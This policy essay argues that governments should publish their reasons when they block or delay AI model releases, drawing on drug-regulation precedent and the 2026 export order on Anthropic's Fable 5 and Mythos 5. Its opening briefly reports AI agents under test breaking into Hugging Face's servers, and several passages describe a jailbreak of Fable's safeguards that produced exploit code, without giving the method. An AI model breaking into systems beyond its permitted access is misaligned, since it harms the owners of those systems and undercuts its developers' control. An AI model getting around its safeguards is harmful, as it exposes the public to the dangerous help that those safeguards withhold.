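When a company chooses to delay a model, it also gives the reasons and decides how much detail to reveal. The explanation may be complete, but readers have no second account to compare it with. They did have one after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August, about six weeks later. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. That case concerned an incident, not a release, but it shows that a developer and independent reviewers can publish detailed technical findings quickly when they want to.

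### What the law requires

None of the main frontier AI laws in the United States and the European Union requires anyone to publish why a model's release was blocked, delayed or abandoned. The laws differ in who can stop a model and what else must be made public.

| Law or code | Who can stop a release | What has to become public |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Nothing about an order to a single company |
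| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, formally | Nothing about individual models |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A list of the models that pose systemic risk, and summaries of training data |
| EU code of practice | The company itself | Summaries of safety reports, in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | A safety framework, and a report on each model the company deploys |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | Much the same as in California |

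American export law keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. It is less clear whether this covers a letter like the one to Anthropic, which came before anyone had applied for a licence. Either way, Lutnick could have published his reasons with sensitive details removed, but no rule required him to.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest power to stop a model. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer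 binding. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used them to remove a model.

The developer has a right to know the exact grounds for such a measure, but the Act gives the public no matching right. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the conduct of investigations, but it does not seem to prevent the Commission from choosing to publish a decision with those parts removed. For medicines, EU law requires the EMA to explain both refusals and withdrawals. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement when a developer gives up on a model during the dialogue.

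The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A company that follows the safety chapter must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and hold the model back if they are not. Before putting a model on the EU market, it must send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision. It has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. If the company drops the model before release, it does not have to send the report.

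California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also ties disclosure to release. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it. Large developers must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Reports of serious safety incidents are confidential too, although the state will publish anonymised summaries of them from 2027.

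SB 53 could still affect what companies say about a delay, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless they do so in good faith. A developer that blamed a delay on marketing when it had found a catastrophic risk might break this rule, but it could lawfully say nothing.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The law will require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but not to explain publicly why they held a model back.

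Publicly traded developers also must not mislead investors, and a blocked flagship model would almost certainly be material to those investors. The developers could meet that duty by describing the regulator's reasons in their own words, as drug companies could before September 2025.

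## Whether AI regulators should publish their reasons

In its statement on the June 2026 order, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe AI models, but objected that this order had not come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* similarly asked what evidence, transparency and due process should apply when a government suspends a model. Publishing the government's reasons would partly answer this, and drug regulators have tried both publishing and withholding theirs.

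### Who compares AI with drugs

Calls for an "FDA for AI" predate the 2026 cases, and most would make developers prove that a model is safe before they sell it. One of the most detailed is *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) with the medical devices that the FDA classes as riskiest. It recommends requiring approval just before a model becomes widely available.

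On disclosure, the institute focuses mostly on what developers should show regulators, auditors and outside researchers. It wants tiered access to protect intellectual property and keep models from leaking. It also wants the law to require officials to keep developers' early submissions confidential.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) comes closer to the question of publication. AI Now, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks the FDA's great strength is that it made an opaque industry produce information. The FDA adds its own analysis to the company's data and sometimes contradicts the company's conclusions. AI Now also suggests rules to stop an agency's leaders from using secrecy to avoid being second-guessed. The report leaves open how much of a developer's own information a regulator should publish, as distinct from its verdict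 on it.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, based mainly on how the US government certifies aircraft. While a model is in training, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets them. The result would resemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

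These works argue in general terms that developers should be open to regulators, and AI Now argues that regulators should be open to the public. The narrower claim that a regulator should explain why it blocked or delayed a particular model is an inference from the history of drug refusals and rejection letters, and it holds only to the extent that the AI and drug industries are alike.

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* praises the Trump administration for treating AI as an opportunity rather than a risk to be contained. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, warned that approval before release would bring "technological stagnation". They object to making developers ask for permission, but the US government blocked models in June without any licensing law, and it could still publish its reasons or withhold them. People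 who distrust regulators have more cause than most to want to read those reasons.

### What publication could achieve

Publishing regulators' reasons would let the public check what developers say. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments, and it quotes an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute who thinks the public cannot rely on their goodwill. On the evening of the June order, only Anthropic gave a detailed account. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not immediately answer a request for comment. Anthropic's first explanation left out the exploit code that it disclosed 18 days later. FDA researchers repeatedly found similar omissions in drug companies' press releases.

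One case cannot show how often AI developers do this. Outsiders can also check an AI developer more easily than a drug company, because anyone with access to a model can test it, while hardly anyone can rerun a drug trial. A regulator's account is therefore most useful when the model is offline or has never been released.

Other developers could learn from published reasons what the government considers unacceptable. Anthropic argued that officials would halt essentially all new releases if they applied the standard behind the June order to everyone, because every developer's safeguards have some weakness. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which gets a little forbidden help in particular circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. A rival preparing its own launch would want to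 know whether officials accepted that distinction, but they had not published an answer.

The Ada Lovelace Institute sees each approval decision as a chance for the regulator to learn, and wants the regulator to share the lessons with companies that build on the model. For drugs, the benefit of sharing such lessons seems to be modest and slow. Anthropic trained a new filter in under three weeks, so AI developers could act on the lessons much sooner than drug companies.

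Publication would also commit officials to their reasons, of which they gave several in June. According to Reuters, the letter to Anthropic cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that, two days after the order, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust.

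*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) recounts a third version, which anonymous officials gave Politico. They said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Officials then spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and imposed the controls when that failed.

All of these explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. A developer can fix a weak safeguard or, if the problem is foreign access, check its users' nationality. Neither step may be enough if officials have lost trust in its managers. If the department had published one explanation on the day, Anthropic and everyone else could have judged whether the terms for lifting the order matched it.

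Written reasons are less good at exposing a political motive, because an official who wants to punish a company or help its rival can usually find a technical ground for doing so. But outsiders can test that ground. If competing models have the same weakness and stay on sale, the official needs to explain why they were treated differently.

It would also help to know who reported the problem. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the administration had asked for the company's feedback. That may be entirely innocent, but AI Now had warned that AI evaluation would probably depend on the computing services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell products that a regulator would have to oversee. A drug regulator seldom acts on evidence from a company with such complicated interests in the product.

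Users of similar models may need a warning too. Anthropic cited its tests of other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to show that Fable was no worse, but customers of those models might conclude that theirs are no better. Most of them use AI through products built by other companies, so they would not know that a warning applied to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that such products identify the underlying model.

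### Objections and replies

A precise account of how an AI model's safeguards failed could serve as instructions for defeating them, whereas nobody can hurt patients with an FDA rejection letter. Two decades of European drug assessments provide no evidence about the risk of publishing such accounts, so this objection is the hardest to answer from the drug record.

A regulator can reduce the danger by leaving out the method while still publishing the type of harm, how serious it was, and whether other models share the problem. It can also withhold the details until there is a fix, as software security researchers commonly do after reporting a flaw to the maker. Waiting does not work for a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The method may then have to stay secret for good.

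Even a one-word reason reveals information. If officials say they blocked a model over biological weapons, attackers learn which model to steal or imitate. This may reveal little new when the model is already on sale, since California's disclosure law covers such risks, but it could reveal a lot about a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

National security officials have secrets of their own, such as classified tests and intelligence about who wants to misuse a model. If developers could read the tests, they might train their models to pass them. Officials can keep these secrets and still publish other information. For example, they could announce that a model failed a classified test of hacking ability without revealing the questions.

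Outsiders cannot tell a real secret from an embarrassing one, and the people who made the decision would also choose what to withhold. The government's refusal to release any of its 30 remaining records on the voluntary framework illustrates this problem. Someone independent therefore has to read the full version.

Commercial objections to publishing reasons look weaker for AI than for drugs. A reviewer who explains why a drug failed has to describe a trial that the company paid for. An AI regulator can report that a model helped a tester attack a computer, and the report need not reveal the training data, code or methods that rivals would most like to copy.

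A regulator that publishes its reasons could still reveal a product that its developer had not announced, as the FDA did with at least 36 drug applications. AI Now notes that start-ups may worry about this more than larger companies do. But newer AI models replace old ones within months, so a short delay before publication would protect most such secrets. The delay would help less if a small developer's investors leave when they learn that the government has blocked its only model.

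Developers may also tell officials less if they expect it to be published. Eva Temkin, a lawyer, thought drug companies were already becoming more guarded, and those companies need the FDA's approval. An AI regulator depends even more than the FDA on what developers volunteer, because it has fewer established tests of its own. It could address much of this concern by publishing its conclusions while keeping meetings and raw submissions private. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also give regulators the power to inspect developers and demand evidence, so that they would not have to rely on developers being open.

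A voluntary scheme has no such power, and a developer can leave it far more easily than a drug company can give up the EU market. AI Now calls the FDA's control over market entry its "big stick" and found nothing comparable for AI. If only developers that join a scheme risk public criticism, the most cooperative ones could end up with the worst publicity.

This is a good reason to be careful with a voluntary scheme, but secrecy also deters developers. In August, some in the industry worried that others would not volunteer for a review whose rules they could not read. The government could agree before each review what it will publish. Whenever it restricts models from developers outside the scheme, it could also publish in the same form, so that staying out would bring no advantage. A statute requiring both review and publication would remove the problem and be close to the process Anthropic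 said it wanted.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

When the FDA reviews a drug application, it decides whether one product helps a defined group of patients enough to justify its risks, and it has usually agreed with the company in advance how to measure that. But nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose AI model. AI Now convened former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss whether AI needs an FDA, and many of them answered "No, at least not in that exact form". AI Now concludes that FDA-style review suits particular applications of AI much better than the models underneath them.

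Without an agreed measure, a decision to block a model rests more on judgement. Readers can check a reason such as "the trial missed its primary endpoint" and compare it with other cases. They can do the same with "the model gives too much help to hackers" only if the regulator also says how much help is too much and how much other models give. AI regulators would therefore have to explain more than drug regulators to be equally informative.

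Anonymity would not work either. FDA researchers could describe 103 refuse-to-file letters without identifying any company, but *Certified Safe* predicts that few AI models will need approval, because training one costs so much. Readers of a notice that "a developer" had postponed a model in June would know which developer it was. A regulator has to name the developer or wait to publish until the name no longer matters. With so few models, however, officials would have few documents to redact.

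The drug timetables are far too slow for AI. The EMA has up to three months to publish its report on a withdrawn application, whereas Fable was offline for 19 days. On that schedule, a report on Fable could have appeared ten weeks after the model came back, and described a safeguard that Anthropic had already replaced. AI Now points out that AI systems keep changing, while a drug is fixed. A regulator would have to say which version its reasons applied to, and update them when the developer fixed the problem.

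Drug companies also start the process themselves, by filing an application. OpenAI had no application pending when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and officials never formally refused anything. A law that covered only decisions on applications would have missed both that request and the order to Anthropic. The duty to publish would instead have to depend on what the government does, and could apply to any order or request, written or spoken, to withhold, delay, restrict or change a model.

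An unapproved drug kept off the market reaches almost no one except trial participants. But an AI developer that cannot release a model may still let its own staff use it, perhaps to help build the next one. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, among the five main challenges for an approval scheme. When officials announce that they have blocked a release, they should also state whether the restriction covers internal use. Otherwise, the public might wrongly assume that nobody is using the model.

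An AI regulator's reasons would also have different readers. Doctors and insurers can act on a regulator's doubts by declining to prescribe or pay for a drug, and AI Now describes them as a second line of defence. It finds few equivalents in AI. The people an AI system affects, such as job applicants, often did not choose it and may not know that anyone is using it on them. Corporate security teams and companies that build on the model could use a technical letter, but almost everyone else would need a plain summary.

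### Five forms of publication

The least a government could publish is a notice that it has restricted a model, giving the date, the version and the legal power it used. It could add a category of reason from a fixed list, such as cyber misuse, biological misuse, foreign access, loss of control or the developer's conduct. This would take almost no effort and would commit officials to a position. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, officials could be more exact and name the requirement the model failed. But *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and devising reliable experiments for them among the major challenges.

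A plain summary would explain in about a page what officials found, how sure they were, whether other models shared the problem, and what would change their decision. A redacted letter would be the government's full statement of reasons to the developer, with the protected passages removed.

The complete version would go only to reviewers with security clearance, such as members of a congressional committee, an inspector general or outside evaluators. They would tell the public whether the evidence supported the summary. This extends the Ada Lovelace Institute's idea of tiered access from the models to the government's decisions about them.

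These forms work best together, with the short ones published first. The table lists terms that adapt drug practice to the faster pace of AI.

| Form | When it appears | Notice to the developer | Developer's reply | Who redacts | Abandoned releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the decision | Within one working day | The order or request itself | Link to its statement | Nobody | Covered after six months, or once the model is public knowledge |
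| Category of reason | With the notice | Stated in the order or request | Link to its statement | Nobody, as the list is fixed | As above |
| Plain summary | Within a week | Two working days to correct errors | Printed alongside, at equal length | Regulator | As above, giving the objections so far |
| Redacted letter | Once there is a fix, or after 60 days with the method removed | Ten days to justify each redaction it wants | Published in full, after the same redactions | Regulator, with security officials | Covered if the regulator had written one |
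| Full version for cleared reviewers | Within a week | Told who will read it | May send them evidence | Nobody, apart from names of intelligence sources | Covered at once |

The deadlines are tight but realistic. The EMA already publishes its summary of a negative opinion on the Friday after the committee meets. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and answered it in detail the same evening. Two working days should be enough for a developer to spot a factual error or a dangerous detail. The ten days for the letter match what Covington's petition asked the FDA to allow, but the developer could not use them to postpone the summary.

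The regulator should make the final decision on redactions, as the EMA does, because a developer would be tempted to remove whatever embarrassed it. Security officials have a similar temptation. The cleared reviewers can restrain both by reporting whether the deletions were justified, which is a good reason to appoint them even if the public never sees the unredacted version.

Their independence would need protecting. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that around a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a recent five-year period, and that the agency regularly waived the rule barring them because it needed their expertise. The problem could well be worse in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few developers or hope to.

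Abandoned releases need their own rule. An AI developer could drop its plans the day before an unfavourable decision, much as drug companies withdraw applications they expect to lose. But developers also postpone and cancel models for ordinary reasons, and a regulator that announced every case would reveal their product plans. It should therefore disclose an abandoned release only if officials had objected to it or asked for changes. The regulator should publish the objection after the six-month delay, which would protect a product that the developer had never announced.

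This rule would not cover a developer that held a model back on its own initiative. A legislature could require developers to explain such decisions, but AI Now warned that American courts might find that some compelled disclosures violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A government that publishes its own reasons largely avoids that problem because it does not force a company to say anything.

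### The June 2026 order in each form

The public information about the order to Anthropic is now enough to reconstruct roughly what each form would have contained, but officials may hold facts that would change that reconstruction.

| Form | What the public would have read | What it would still have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of the decision | From 12 June, foreign nationals need a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, under export control law | Any reason. Anthropic announced this much itself |
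| Category of reason | Foreign access, cyber misuse, the developer's conduct, or some combination | How serious the problem was, and whether other models had it |
| Plain summary | The kind of bypass, the exploit code, the concern about foreign users, and the condition for lifting the order | The exact method, and any intelligence about foreign users |
| Redacted letter | The two legal grounds and the licence requirement | The government's evidence, which the letter apparently did not contain |
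| Full version for cleared reviewers | The reviewers' verdict on the evidence | The evidence itself |

Even naming a category of reason would have helped explain the order. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak of Fable. But Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so a way around Fable's safeguards does not obviously explain why the government restricted Mythos too. Barring foreigners also does not stop an American from using the jailbreak. The fear of foreign military intelligence fits the terms of the order better. Officials may still have cared mainly about the jailbreak and used the only legal power readily available, in which case picking a category would have made them admit that.

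The FDA must state the deficiencies behind its decision in a rejection letter, but Lutnick's letter apparently gave no evidence, so removing the redactions would have explained little. Publishing letters is of limited use unless the law also requires officials to include their reasons.

A plain summary would have helped most readers more. Using only facts that later became public, it might have read like this:

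> On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. It was concerned that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a software flaw. The department [had / had not] checked whether other models could do the same. It will lift the restriction when [condition].

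The government has never publicly confirmed that the Amazon research led to the order, so officials might have written the third sentence differently or left it out. The two gaps in brackets matter more, because nobody outside the government can fill them in. The first concerns Anthropic's best argument, that weaker models available for anyone to buy could produce the same result. Officials could have said so if they had compared the models and disagreed, but the public would have had good reason to doubt the order if they had made no comparison.

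The second gap made it hard to judge how the episode ended. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter and made a list of promises to the government. If officials had published a condition in June, readers could have seen whether the filter met it or whether the government had actually lifted the controls in exchange for the promises.

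The summary probably would not have helped attackers much, because Anthropic had already described the technique in general terms on 12 June and both models were offline. The greater risk was to the other models that could do the same thing, because they were still in use. Officials would have had to warn those models' developers before publishing, ideally within the same week.

It is unclear from public accounts what the Commerce Department's own testers thought of Fable's safeguards. Cleared reviewers with access to the testers' evaluation could have settled this and told the public within a week or two whether the evaluation supported the order.

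The public would have learned more about the officials' concerns with GPT-5.6 from even a single category on a fixed list than it has from OpenAI or the government.
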